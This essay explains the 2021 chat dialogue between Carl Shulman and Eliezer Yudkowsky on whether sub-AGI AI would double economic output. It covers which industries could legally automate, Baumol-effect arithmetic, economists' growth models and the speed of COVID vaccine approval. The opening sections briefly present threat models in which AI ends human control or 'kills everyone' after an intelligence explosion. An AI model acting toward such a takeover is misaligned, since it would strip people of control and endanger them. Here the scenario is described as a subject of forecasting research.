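# The 2021 dialogue between Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky on how AI would change the economy

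## The conversation, the people in it and the question they disputed

On 21 and 22 September 2021, Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, debated in a chat room how AI would affect the economy before it became powerful enough to end human control of the world. Both accepted that AI could reach that point, but they disagreed about the years leading up to it. Shulman held that AI systems less capable than humans would already add enormous sums to economic output, because many large industries are free to use them. Yudkowsky expected output to grow at its ordinary rate until very near the end, partly because law and institutional inertia would keep weaker AI out of most places where it could help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, published the chat log on 4 December 2021 as *Shulman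 and Yudkowsky on AI progress*.

The answer affects how much warning people would get. In *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay that forms the background to the whole argument, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano claimed that weaker AI would already have thrown the world into turmoil by the time overwhelmingly powerful AI arrived, and that people would probably be alarmed by then. In Yudkowsky's picture, the economic statistics look normal until AI kills everyone.

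### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all human mental work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. AI Impacts, a group that collects data on past technological change, gives the usual speeds in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), following the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano measures takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. His "slow" takeoff would last a few years, which is only moderate on Bostrom's scale, so the label makes him sound more relaxed than he is.

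An intelligence explosion (the participants often say "foom") is rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI does the work of improving AI. On the afternoon of 21 September, Christiano sketched how one might go. AI output doubles about once a year while people drive the research. Then AI takes over the research, and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on. The series 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to twelve months, so in theory all the later doublings would fit within a year. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but the ordinary economy would have little time to react.

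Yudkowsky doubted that the approach to this point would be so orderly. A week earlier, in the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, he answered Christiano's claim that AI mediocre at self-improvement must come before AI that is great at it. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on the multiplication factor, the number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Factors of 0.999 and 1.001 look almost identical, but after ten thousand generations the first pile has about one 22,000th of the neutrons it started with, and the second has about 22,000 times as many. On this view, a mediocre self-improver may well come first, by a month or an hour, and earn nobody anything. Christiano replied that if some system could explode in a day, another system years earlier could have done it in a month, and that one would have gone first. He called this the real disagreement,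 and the dispute about the economy depends heavily on it, because if there is a sharp threshold, useful AI below it might not have much time to spread.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. An industry's value added is what it sells minus what it buys from other industries, and this is its contribution to GDP. Without the subtraction, statisticians would count the same steel twice, once at the mill and again in the car. The larger an industry's value added, the more its growth can raise GDP. If an industry makes up 2.5 percent of GDP and its output quadruples while everything else stays the same, GDP rises by 7.5 percent. Yudkowsky thought world GDP was one of the smoothest numbers around for this sort of reason. It sums many small things, and production has many stages, so a leap in one stage runs into a bottleneck at the next.

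### The people

Yudkowsky has argued for some two decades that superhuman AI would by default be a catastrophe. In the autumn of 2021 he held a series of long conversations with researchers who were more hopeful, and MIRI reports in its index to them that he found the outlook "incredibly grim". Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a new nonprofit working on how to make AI systems do what people intend. He was the main defender of gradual takeoff, but he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, as he told Scott Alexander, who retold the debate for lay readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

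Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research among other things. She had developed the "biological anchors" method, which forecasts when AGI will arrive by comparing the computation AI needs with the computation living things perform. In these chats she often explained Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views to each other, and pressed Yudkowsky for testable predictions.

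Shulman was at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford. He was less of a public figure than the others, and they deferred to him on facts. During the afternoon, Yudkowsky joked that he might beat expert forecasters at predicting an AI product's economic effect if he could ask Shulman whom to ask, and Christiano proposed having Shulman "sanity-check" their predictions. That evening, Yudkowsky asked how independently Shulman, Christiano and Open Philanthropy had reached their shared opinions. Cotra answered that little of Open Philanthropy's thinking was independent of Shulman, "the source of all opinions".

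The question was a joke but a fair one, because agreement among three people is weaker evidence if they reached it by talking to each other. Shulman answered separately for each view. He had worked out his views on the evolution of brains long before, and Christiano had heard some of those points from him and found others alone. Shulman had formed his views on AI's share of the economy himself. He had already believed that sudden jumps in technology were rare, and data from AI Impacts had made him more confident.

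### The exchange that drew Shulman in

The argument over which industries AI could enter began a week before Shulman joined it. On 14 September Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds* and then debated it with Christiano. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until everybody died, because he didn't see what weak AI would be allowed to improve. He said that regulation made up most of the cost of airplanes and medical technology, and that housing was illegal to build. Designing a vaccine took a day and getting permission to sell it took years, he argued, so a cleverer designer would save almost no time. Christiano replied two minutes later by listing factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines.

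The same question came up on 21 September, in the Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky transcript that comes directly before Shulman's. Yudkowsky said he could believe in world output doubling before AGI on a parallel Earth with open borders and no legal limits on the supply of housing or medical care. That world, he said, would already be building new fenced and gated cities for driverless cars that handle 99 percent of situations, while in ours such cars are "economically almost worthless".

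Then, at 14:12, he made the remark that set off the rest of the discussion. He said the economy would not accept much input from AI at the level of a chimp or a village idiot, or from AI that resembled a strange immigrant. There might be a period of two years, or of three months, when odd half-genius systems existed but still could not get permission to build houses. After that, he said, AGI would start its own economy.

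Christiano said he did not understand why Yudkowsky kept talking about houses and healthcare. He expected AI to go mostly into making better chips and software, and outside AI itself, he saw manufacturing as the main area open to it. Cotra added that huge gains could come entirely from industries that regulators mostly leave alone and customers never see, such as hardware and software research, manufacturing and shipping logistics. She noted that Google was using machine learning that year to allocate work among its AI chips, and that programmers were starting to use Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, for routine tasks.

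Yudkowsky was unimpressed by the Google example, because once the chips are sharing work efficiently there is nothing more to gain. He thought a much stronger Codex could matter in many more places, but his hunch was that even ten times as many programmers would not raise world GDP much, and he said he could easily be wrong about that. Cotra had meant the narrower point that nobody had stopped Google from doing it, so nobody would be likely to stop the industry's next behind-the-scenes improvement.

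Christiano then largely conceded housing and healthcare. He said they are slow and hard to change and have limited effects on everything else, so nobody expects explosive growth to start there. He was interested instead in the industry, worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, that makes computing hardware, builds data centers, extracts the raw materials and builds the factories that make the hardware. That is under 1 percent of a world economy of nearly 100 trillion dollars. He guessed that it would reach 10 to 20 percent, counting software and research, by the time AI took over the improvement of AI.

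Yudkowsky shifted his position slightly here. World GDP had never seemed relevant to him, since doubling the world's hardware might bring AGI forward by only about three months (Christiano guessed closer to a year). But if much more effective AI were used throughout the chip manufacturing cycle, with nothing outside AI holding it up, that would be a bigger part of an explosion than he usually pictured. He imagined world GDP rising by only 10 percent because computing, at 2.5 percent of the total, had quadrupled. The exact figure is 7.5 percent, as worked out above, but either way a fourfold rise in the one industry that feeds AI progress could barely show in the total.

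By mid-afternoon the two sides no longer disagreed about houses, but they had not settled how much of the economy fit Christiano's and Cotra's view, and nobody had added it up. They went on to discuss brains, forecasting methods, possible bets and, briefly, self-duplicating factories. The conversation petered out shortly after six, when Yudkowsky ran low on energy. Shulman posted his first message at 20:30. He began its economic part by rejecting the claim that "regulation strangles all big GDP boosts", then went through American GDP industry by industry.

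### What the transcript contains

The evening part of the two-part Shulman and Yudkowsky log runs from 20:30 to 22:39 on 21 September and is nearly all between the two men. Shulman's long opening message begins with animal brains. Christiano had argued that humans differ from chimps mainly in brain size, and Yudkowsky that size helps only a brain that already has good algorithms. If size matters most, AI should improve fairly predictably as companies buy more computing. Elephants are a difficult case for that view because their brains have about two and a half times the mass of ours and three times the neurons. Shulman pointed out that 98 percent of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which seems to be occupied with controlling the trunk, and that the human cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's. He leaned toward the view that size and experience are the key, but said the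 evidence did not cleanly settle the question.

Shulman moved from brains to industries and then to the history of technology, where he agreed with Christiano that big jumps are rare. Yudkowsky applied Shulman's style of reasoning to the COVID vaccines, where he thought it would have produced a far too optimistic forecast, and asked for a scenario with a normal number of disasters. Shulman replied that past growth figures already include such disasters. They then discussed which events would show that the world was behaving as Yudkowsky expected, followed by AI chip sales, entertainment chatbots, machine translation and Amazon's warehouses, until Shulman went to bed.

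The morning part, from 3:05 to 11:25 on 22 September, involved more people and much less economics. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, opened it by trying to restate the whole dispute. He wrote that both camps extrapolate trends, but that Yudkowsky's camp also believes in a single underlying capacity, something like general cognition, which goes from absent to human level or above with nothing in between. Christiano's camp, in his account, sees only more and more general rules of thumb with higher and higher impact. If so, Shah thought, the two camps might agree on everything until the jump, and no bet between them would be settled in time. The rest of the discussion was about scaling laws, the measured regularities that link a model's size and training to its performance, and whether they would hold for GPT-4. Shulman returned only for about the last 15 minutes.

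The dialogue was an informal chat, and its claims deserve the weight of informal remarks. Shulman linked one source for the sizes of industries, a release from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and otherwise gave round figures from memory. He showed no calculation for his largest claim, that very capable chatbots would be enough to more than double GDP. Yudkowsky had said that afternoon that he did not think he knew numbers. Rob Bensinger of MIRI lightly edited and posted the series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. A note at the start of its first transcript, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, describes that transcript as a complete record of several Discord channels, in which the editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences and moved some messages for clarity.

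In the same place Yudkowsky asks readers to report what he replied to a particular person rather than announce his "main idea", because he says different things depending on where the other person is stuck. That is a sensible rule for all four participants, and it matters most for robots and governments, which the log covers only briefly. On robots, it chiefly records Shulman's remark that current law permits robotic factories and that the limit is which tasks robots can do cheaply enough. Governments appear mainly as regulators of vaccines. Shulman and Yudkowsky both said more elsewhere. Yudkowsky discussed automated factories with Christiano that same afternoon, and on 25 September Shulman joined him in a conversation about whether the United States and China could coordinate on AI.

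## Which industries could adopt AI under existing law, and how much output that would add

Shulman's answer to the claim about regulation has four steps:

1. Much of the economy can already automate without breaking any law.
2. What limits automation there is the range of tasks that machines can do cheaply enough.
3. Where the law demands a licensed professional, that person can pass on a machine's advice.
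4. So capable enough AI could more than double GDP, even if some industries lag far behind.

In the 2021 dialogue with Yudkowsky, Shulman spends much more time on which industries could adopt AI than on how much output that would add. He discusses the industries over ten short paragraphs, but gives only one sentence to the doubling of GDP, which he qualifies with "I'd say".

### The industries on the list

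Current law permits robotic factories. Tesla had planned to automate its factories more fully, but robots could not do enough of the tasks at a low enough cost. Companies can build new factories wherever officials are friendly. The law also allows software to run farm machinery and food processing. Warehousing faces few rules, and the limits of robot software held back automation in Amazon's warehouses. Regulators had been keen to permit self-driving cars with accident rates like those of human drivers.

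Restaurants, grocery stores and hotels could use machines that see and hear to take orders or track stock, as Amazon's Go shops did. Shulman put the gains there at hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought robots cheap enough to replace low-wage staff would also be valuable, but a lower priority. If a machine costs about the same to develop and run either way, it saves more by replacing higher-paid work. He called the internals of software development "almost wholly unregulated" and saw room for AI in sales and management at financial firms.

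Shulman then turned to the industries Yudkowsky had complained about. He said a doctor or lawyer could "mechanically administer the advice of the machine" and so serve many more people, and a builder could still profit from doing whatever the law allows more efficiently. This goes further than Christiano, who had largely given up on housing and healthcare that afternoon. Later in the evening, Shulman put pharmaceuticals among the most regulated tenth of industries, but said startups were applying AI to drug design and had met no regulatory barrier at that stage.

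The argument that licensed workers could relay an AI's judgments is plausible for work that consists of judgment. It is weaker for physical care. A doctor who reads out a machine's diagnosis can see more patients, but somebody still has to change the dressings. The argument also assumes that licensing bodies would tolerate the practice.

### The list against the official figures

Shulman drew on the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised Estimate)* (2021), a quarterly US government release. He pointed to page 11, but the dollar values by industry are on page 23. The table compares his industry sizes with the closest line in that release and with the same line in the tables that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) issued in January 2026. The official figures are value added in billions of current dollars, at annual rates.

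| Shulman's industry | His size in 2021 | Closest official line | Early 2021 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | trillions | Manufacturing | 2,444 | 2,951 |
| Logistics | hundreds of billions | Transportation and warehousing | 620 | 1,034 |
| Driving | hundreds of billions | Partly in the line above | – | – |
| Restaurants, grocery stores, hotels | about a trillion | Accommodation and food services | 574 | 980 |
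| | | Retail trade, including grocery stores | 1,315 | 1,943 |
| Software | nearly half a trillion | Partly in information | 1,227 | 1,719 |
| Finance | over a trillion | Finance and insurance | 1,805 | 2,493 |
| Sales and marketing | "big" | None: every industry does it | – | – |
| Health care | none given | Health care and social assistance | 1,640 | 2,392 |
| Law | none given | Partly in professional, scientific and technical services | 1,713 | 2,523 |
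| Construction | hundreds of billions | Construction | 940 | 1,344 |
| Farming | none given | Agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting | 213 | 266 |

Shulman's estimates are fairly accurate for round numbers typed into a chat. He underestimated finance, which was already at 1.8 trillion dollars. His trillion for restaurants, grocery stores and hotels looks somewhat high for 2021, because restaurants and hotels came to 574 billion, and grocery stores would have had to supply a third of all retail value added to bring the total to a trillion. The release doesn't list driving or software separately, so it can't be used to check his figures for them.

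Official figures also change after publication. The newer series in the St. Louis Fed's *Value Added by Industry* (2026) puts finance and insurance at $2,751 billion for the third quarter of 2025, about 10 percent more than in the January table, and at $2,935 billion for the second quarter of 2026.

Shulman did not say what share of the economy his list covers, but it can be calculated from the release. Seven official industry categories match those he described as open: farming, manufacturing, retail, transport and warehousing, information, finance, and hotels and restaurants. They made up $8.2 trillion of a $22.1 trillion economy, or 37 percent. Adding wholesale trade, head offices and administrative services, which consist largely of selling and office work that he also thought open, brings the total to 48 percent. Adding professional and technical services, which range from engineering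 and consulting to law, brings it to 56 percent. All three percentages were the same in the third quarter of 2025.

Only a generous count puts most value added in industries where automation is already legal. Real estate accounted for another 14 percent, much of it the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves, which AI can hardly lower. Government came to 12 percent, health care to 7 and construction to 4.

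### Why cheap goods in some industries raise total output only so far

Yudkowsky raised a problem that remains even in industries open to AI. Amazon, he said, can't ship ten times as much stuff just because its warehouse costs fall by a factor of ten. Shulman replied that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen and that it still had plenty of market share to take. Gaining market share would do little for GDP, however, because sales that Amazon takes from another shop add nothing to the total. The effect on GDP depends on how much labor and material is saved and what people do with it.

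Economists call the general problem the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. When some industries become much more productive, their products get cheaper and take up a smaller share of spending, while industries that improve slowly take up more of it and hold back total growth. Farming once made up most of the economy but is now under 1 percent of American value added, so a further tenfold improvement in farming would hardly raise GDP.

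How much this matters depends on how willing people are to replace slow-growing goods with cheap ones. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of a good raises the relative quantity people buy by only about 5 percent, so haircuts and hospital care don't give way to more and more phones. Let s be the share of value added in the industries that AI transforms. If their output grows by a factor x and the output of all other industries by a factor y, then at an elasticity of 0.5 total output grows by the factor

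Y = 1 / (s/x + (1 − s)/y)

If the transformed industries' products become almost free, x becomes very large, s/x approaches zero, and Y approaches y/(1 − s). If the other industries produce only what they did before, y is 1 and total output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level. For output to double, s must be 0.5.

But the transformed industries no longer need their workers. Suppose labor is the only input, so that a share s of all workers was employed there, and suppose everyone finds work in the other industries. Those industries then have 1/(1 − s) times as many workers as before and produce 1/(1 − s) times as much. The limit becomes 1/(1 − s)², and doubling needs s of only about 0.29. Applied to the official figures for early 2021, the two limits look like this:

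| Industries that become almost free | Share s | Limit if no worker moves | Limit if all freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven lines that match Shulman's list | 37% | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Those, plus wholesale trade, head offices and administrative services | 48% | 1.9 times | 3.7 times |
| Those, plus professional and technical services | 56% | 2.3 times | 5.2 times |

Shulman's claim about doubling therefore holds despite the Baumol effect, provided that the displaced workers find other jobs or that one takes the widest reading of his list. But it holds only in the limit, as the transformed industries' output becomes "almost free", which is a demanding assumption. If output per worker in those industries rises by a factor A, and workers move to where they add the most to total output, total output grows by the factor 1/(s/√A + 1 − s)². With s at 37 percent, a tenfold improvement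 gives 1.8 times today's output, and doubling takes an improvement of about 23 times. With s at 56 percent, doubling takes an improvement of a bit over four times.

The result depends on several assumptions, including an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If people could not substitute at all, doubling output would require an s of 0.5 even if every worker moved. With an elasticity of 0.75, it would require an s of only 0.16.

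Another assumption is that labor is the only input. In the third quarter of 2025, employees' pay made up 56 percent of the value added of American nonfinancial corporations, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. If a product could be made without employees but still needed the same machines, buildings and energy, it would cost about 44 percent as much as before. Its cost would fall by a factor of 2.3 rather than 23. To get near the limit, AI would also have to make the machines cheaper, or investors would have to accumulate many more of them.

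The formula also assumes that AI doesn't help the other industries at all. The step about licensed professionals weakens that assumption, which helps Shulman's case. If the seven lines became almost free and nobody changed jobs, the rest of the economy would need to produce only 26 percent more for total output to double. Shulman imagined charismatic chatbots coaching manual workers to raise their skill, which would be one way to achieve that increase.

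He also wrote that AI able to do all this would make AI and hardware researchers so valuable that much of the effort would go into the intelligence explosion instead. Before that point, the weaknesses that stop AI from fully automating AI research would also "mess up activity" elsewhere, to varying degrees. The doubling is therefore a claim about what such AI could do, and it might never show up in GDP.

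### Economists who expect small gains, and those who expect large ones

The low estimates use much the same arithmetic with smaller numbers. According to *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), while AI is replacing workers, a small improvement in automation raises GDP in proportion to the AI sector's share of GDP. If that sector is 2 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent more productive, GDP rises by about 0.2 percent.

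Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that within ten years AI could profitably take over tasks worth about 4.6 percent of the economy, at an average cost saving of about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a rise in productivity of under 0.7 percent over the whole decade. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a survey of this literature, suggests that even modest savings may not spread, because the evidence comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI.

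Acemoglu and Shulman hardly contradict each other. Acemoglu multiplied two small numbers because he was assessing the chatbots of a few years ago, while Shulman assumed AI for which both numbers are large. Acemoglu's estimate is little help in predicting what would happen if the 4.6 percent rose to 40 percent.

A second group of economists takes very capable AI seriously but still expects limits. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. Tasks in the model are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that still need slowly improving human labor, which Jones calls "weak links", hold growth back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds the same kind of ceiling for research. With unlimited computing power, research capacity could reach at most L(1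 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where L is human labor, α is AI's capability and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is −2, which is the limit for workers who all move.

Physical work is the obvious candidate for a weak link. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is named for an old observation in robotics that handling objects is easy for people and hard for machines. It calls a task a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, does too. If computing power is finite, people can keep such work because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, they keep it when at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price, which is a much stronger assumption.

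The disagreement is clearest in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate from the spring of 2023 between the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu about AI that can do most or all human tasks. In Clancy's hypothetical example, inventing things takes many tasks, all of them necessary, and machines take over half of them. Progress doesn't speed up at first, because the other half takes as long as before. The rate of progress doubles only if the displaced people retrain and help with the remaining tasks. In the terms used above, the elasticity is zero and s is 0.5.

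Clancy then considered change over time. If machines take over 1 percent of tasks a year and each remaining task gets 1 percent harder a year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at a steady 2 percent. He thought this described the twentieth century quite well. Machines replaced dockworkers and human calculators, but those changes are hardly visible on a chart of American growth.

Besiroglu replied that bottlenecks reduce the effect of digital workers but don't eliminate it. If AI automated 75 percent of tasks, it might take ten times as many digital workers to match the effect of doubling all human inputs, but chips are easy to multiply. He thought output could rise by one or two orders of magnitude even if AI never learned the remaining quarter. The formula that assumes all workers move to the remaining tasks supports the lower end of that range if the elasticity is 0.5, when output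 is limited to 16 times today's level. At an elasticity of zero, the limit is four times. Besiroglu also said the past might be a poor guide because earlier machines each took over a small piece of production and required expensive changes around them, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once.

He put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent if AI automated the vast majority of tasks, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. At 20 percent a year, output would rise sixfold in a decade. Shulman's single doubling is much smaller, so it could happen even if Clancy is right that explosive growth is unlikely.

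Shulman returned to the Baumol effect in a June 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit (Wiblin and Harris 2024, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*). He called it the biggest of the economists' objections and said that many versions of it depend on quietly rejecting the premise that AI can learn whatever humans learn. People say, for example, that an economy with unlimited AI researchers would still need marketing, management or entrepreneurs. He answered that humans learn to do all those jobs, so such AI would do them too. He said that several capable economists who first told him explosive growth was impossible turned out to be assuming that the AI would fail at many human tasks.

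This is a good reply about AGI, but it doesn't defend the 2021 claim, which was about earlier AI. Such AI by definition still fails at some things people do, so the Baumol effect fully applies. Shulman's account of computing in the same interview shows how strong the effect can be. Arithmetic has become billions of times cheaper since people did it for a living, but society did not become billions of times richer, because nothing else improved as much. He expected extra computing to become more valuable as computers became able to do a larger share of tasks. That share is s, and most of the disagreement about GDP before AGI is about how large s gets.

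### What studies have measured so far

Shulman saw the fewest legal obstacles to AI in software, so that industry should show most clearly how AI affects output when the law doesn't restrict its use. The closest category in official statistics is the information industry, which includes software publishers. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, it grew at an annual rate of 10.6 percent after inflation in the third quarter of 2025. It makes up less than 6 percent of the economy, so it added about half a percentage point to a GDP growth rate of 4.4 percent. AI's share of that contribution can't be determined from these figures.

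The Baumol effect can also work within a single trade. A software release requires deciding what to build, writing the code, testing it and getting it to users. If coding made up a third of the work and AI did all of it, releases could rise by only 50 percent under the formula for workers who stay put, until programmers moved to the other tasks or AI learned those too. Yudkowsky's hunch about ten times as many programmers could prove right because of such a limit, at least for AI that mainly writes code.

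In a field study reported in 2025, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average. The gains went mostly to less experienced workers, as *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also notes, citing the study. In Yudkowsky's gloomy picture of the future, companies might instead replace customer service they already hated with chatbots that do the job even worse. The study can't rule that out, because it covered agents working with an assistant, not firms that had dismissed their agents.

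A 15 percent gain is large for one tool but far short of doubling the economy. If every worker in the seven industries that match Shulman's list improved by that much, total output would rise by about 5 percent under the formula. The direction of the effect is much less uncertain than its size. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, more AI raises output per worker no matter how easily AI substitutes for labor, although wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute.

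Sales staff work in every industry, so the national accounts can't isolate AI's effect on their work. Finance has its own line in the accounts, but an effect there would still be hard to spot. After inflation, value added in finance and insurance grew by 0.3 percent in 2022, shrank by 1.3 percent in 2023 and grew by 0.1 percent in 2024. It then grew at an annual rate of 9.4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 7.0 percent in the third. AI may have contributed, but so may rising markets, and the later revision to a single quarter's current-dollar figure was larger than most plausible effects of AI.

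### Rules that do not exist yet

A reader of the transcript objected to the method of surveying current law, because regulation may arrive only once AI is about to transform an industry. People have little reason to lobby against a machine that can't do their job, so an industry may have no rules about AI simply because AI has not yet threatened it. On this view, Shulman's survey shows where automation was legal in September 2021 but is much weaker evidence of where it would stay legal.

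The objection is stronger for some industries on the list than for others. Officials can't easily see whether a person or a machine wrote a company's internal code, and a factory can move abroad if its home state turns hostile to AI. Drivers, shop workers and bank staff work in view of customers, their jobs can't move abroad, and in many places they have unions or licensing rules that new restrictions could build on. The seven lines that match Shulman's list make up 37 percent of value added. If new rules kept AI out of retail, transport and finance alone, the remaining lines would make up 20 percent, which is less than the 29 percent that doubling requires even when every displaced worker finds another job.

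## Whether delay and mismanagement would cancel the gains

Even where the law allows automation, people may take decades to adopt it, or may adopt it badly. Yudkowsky relied on this point in his main answer to Shulman's list of industries. He asked why anyone should expect the world to take these opportunities when it ignores so many others, and mostly did not address the industries individually.

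### Yudkowsky's objection and Shulman's replies

He made the argument in about twenty minutes on the evening of 21 September 2021, in the log of Shulman and Yudkowsky. In steps, it runs:

1. Societies leave obvious gains unused for years, including gains that existing technology makes possible.
2. A list of opportunities counts the gains on offer, with no estimate of how many will go to waste.
3. Applied to early 2020, the same method would have predicted a much better response to COVID than the world managed.
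4. So the list can't serve as a forecast until someone states a discount, and Shulman hadn't.

Yudkowsky compared Shulman's account of the economy to a recipe that listed cheerful ingredients but left out "how many teaspoons of disaster to add". He asked for a concrete, typical scenario with as many disasters as a history book. He said Shulman and Christiano might adjust for disasters automatically, but he did not know how to do that himself.

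This claim is weaker than saying the gains will come to nothing. Later that evening he said he would not be shocked if the next generation of GPT models made good machine translation possible, or if a great many people then used it. But he didn't put the chance above 50 percent that things would go well enough for translation to let more people work across borders and raise world output.

Shulman thought vaccines were a poor comparison because few industries are as heavily regulated as pharmaceuticals. He said regulators had also moved much faster than normal during the pandemic, even if the result was "abysmal relative to what would be reasonable". A reader of the transcript added that Yudkowsky's imagined forecast depended on heavily regulated countries acting sensibly, while many of Shulman's uses of AI, such as automating factories and call centers, were easy opportunities.

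His more general reply was that past figures for GDP and AI progress already contain "a normal rate of insanity and screwups". For example, companies had gone a decade without scaling neural networks as far as they could afford to, and social media's role in politics was driving regulation of AI. Extending the trends therefore assumes that people will keep making mistakes at the usual rate. He added that AI would be such a powerful technology that it would still be a lot bigger after "a historically typical haircut".

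Shulman never estimated how much delay and mismanagement would reduce the gains, but the earlier calculation shows how large a reduction his GDP claim allows. If every displaced worker finds another job, doubling output requires industries with at least 29 percent of value added to become almost free. The seven official lines that match Shulman's list account for 37 percent. Output can therefore still double if waste and delay keep AI out of a fifth of that 37 percent, but not if they keep it out of a quarter. On the widest reading of his list, which covers 56 percent of value added, output can still double if they keep AI out of a little under half.

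Halving the gains would therefore prevent the doubling on either count. The gain would still be up to 50 percent on the narrow count and 93 percent on the wide one, and an economy growing 2 percent a year takes about twenty years to grow by 50 percent. Shulman's modest claim, that AI's effect would still be large after the discount, is much safer than his claim about doubling.

In these figures, the gains are smaller because some industries never adopt AI. With delay, the whole gain may still arrive, but too slowly for anyone to notice. A 50 percent rise in output spread over twenty years adds only 2 percentage points a year to growth.

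### The COVID vaccines

Yudkowsky wrote the forecast he thought Shulman's style of reasoning would have produced in early 2020. Some countries would let companies build factories for mRNA vaccines long before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one. Individuals, or a few countries such as Israel, would pay high prices for early doses. Their experience would show that the vaccines worked, and developed countries would stop acting in unison. The FDA probably wouldn't ban testing, and Trump would overrule the agency if it got in the way.

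Part of this happened. Operation Warp Speed, an American government program, paid companies to make vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. *mr trump as hero*, an admiring blog post by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes someone who recalls a White House meeting in February 2020 where staff worried that the FDA would not remove more barriers, and Trump told them to bring its managers in. One person's memory is weak evidence, but the scene is close to what Yudkowsky's imaginary forecaster expected.

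The imaginary forecaster would have been wrong about testing. Until the FDA relaxed its rule on 29 February 2020, American hospital and university laboratories needed its authorization to use tests they had developed themselves. The prediction that some countries would break from the others was also mostly wrong. China gave some people vaccines under an emergency program that summer, and Russia registered one in August before large trials, but the rich Western countries waited for trial results and then authorized vaccines within three weeks of one another. Israel began vaccinating on 19 December, eight days after the American authorization.

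| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large trials |
| 11 August | Russia registers its Sputnik V vaccine |
| 9 November | Pfizer announces that its vaccine works |
| 2 December | Britain authorizes Pfizer's vaccine |
| 11 December | The United States authorizes it |
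| 21 December | The European Union authorizes it |

Nearly eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and Britain's authorization of Pfizer's vaccine. Only the last three weeks came after Pfizer's first results, so the final review was a small part of the delay. Trials took most of the time. It is hard to say how much of that to blame on regulators, because the vaccines had to be tested anyway, but regulators decided how much evidence was enough. In October, for example, the FDA told companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the final dose.

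One reader of the transcript guessed that immediate approval would have cut the time to a COVID vaccine to about three months. Another cited Peter Wildeford's 2017 tally of important vaccines, which took an average of 29 years from research to distribution and a minimum of four, for rabies. On those numbers, the world took nearly four times as long as it needed to, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint, but only about a thirtieth of the usual time, which supports Shulman's reply. The comparison with the usual time makes regulators look somewhat better than they should, because the average includes diseases that were much harder to vaccinate against.

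Shulman cited his own betting record as evidence. He had correctly bet that high demand would make the approval and rollout of vaccines faster and more successful than ever before. He had also lost a 50-50 bet that the United States would control the pandemic under Trump. He gave no dates or stakes, so it is unclear from the log how bold the bets were. Optimism about vaccines was certainly uncommon in the summer of 2020. In July, Fortune (2020) reported that one play-money prediction market gave a 59 percent chance that approval would come after the first quarter of 2021. Another, Prediki, put the chance of mass production before January at one in five.

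Two bets prove little, and losing one at even odds is not a serious mistake. Still, a few companies with a guaranteed buyer could deliver a vaccine, while controlling the pandemic required thousands of agencies, schools, employers and households to act well at the same time. If that difference explains the two results, the discount for delay and mismanagement should be small where one company can adopt AI and keep the profit, as in software, and larger where many organizations have to change together.

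Readers also disputed whether the vaccines were the fastest ever. In 1957 American officials gave manufacturers cultures of a new influenza virus on 12 May, trials began in late July, and a vaccine was available in Britain in October, about five months after manufacturers received the virus, though supplies were limited at first. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, people in more than 16 countries had received doses by 19 November, about seven months after scientists identified the virus. So Shulman's "unprecedently fast" is true only if influenza vaccines are excluded.

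The exception helps to explain where delay comes from. Manufacturers update influenza vaccines every year, and regulators treat a new strain as a change to a familiar product, which doesn't need a new trial of whether it prevents disease. Delays are longest for the first product of its kind. An improved version of software that a company already uses is like the updated influenza vaccine, but a machine that diagnoses patients without a doctor is more like the first mRNA vaccine, without an emergency to speed up the process.

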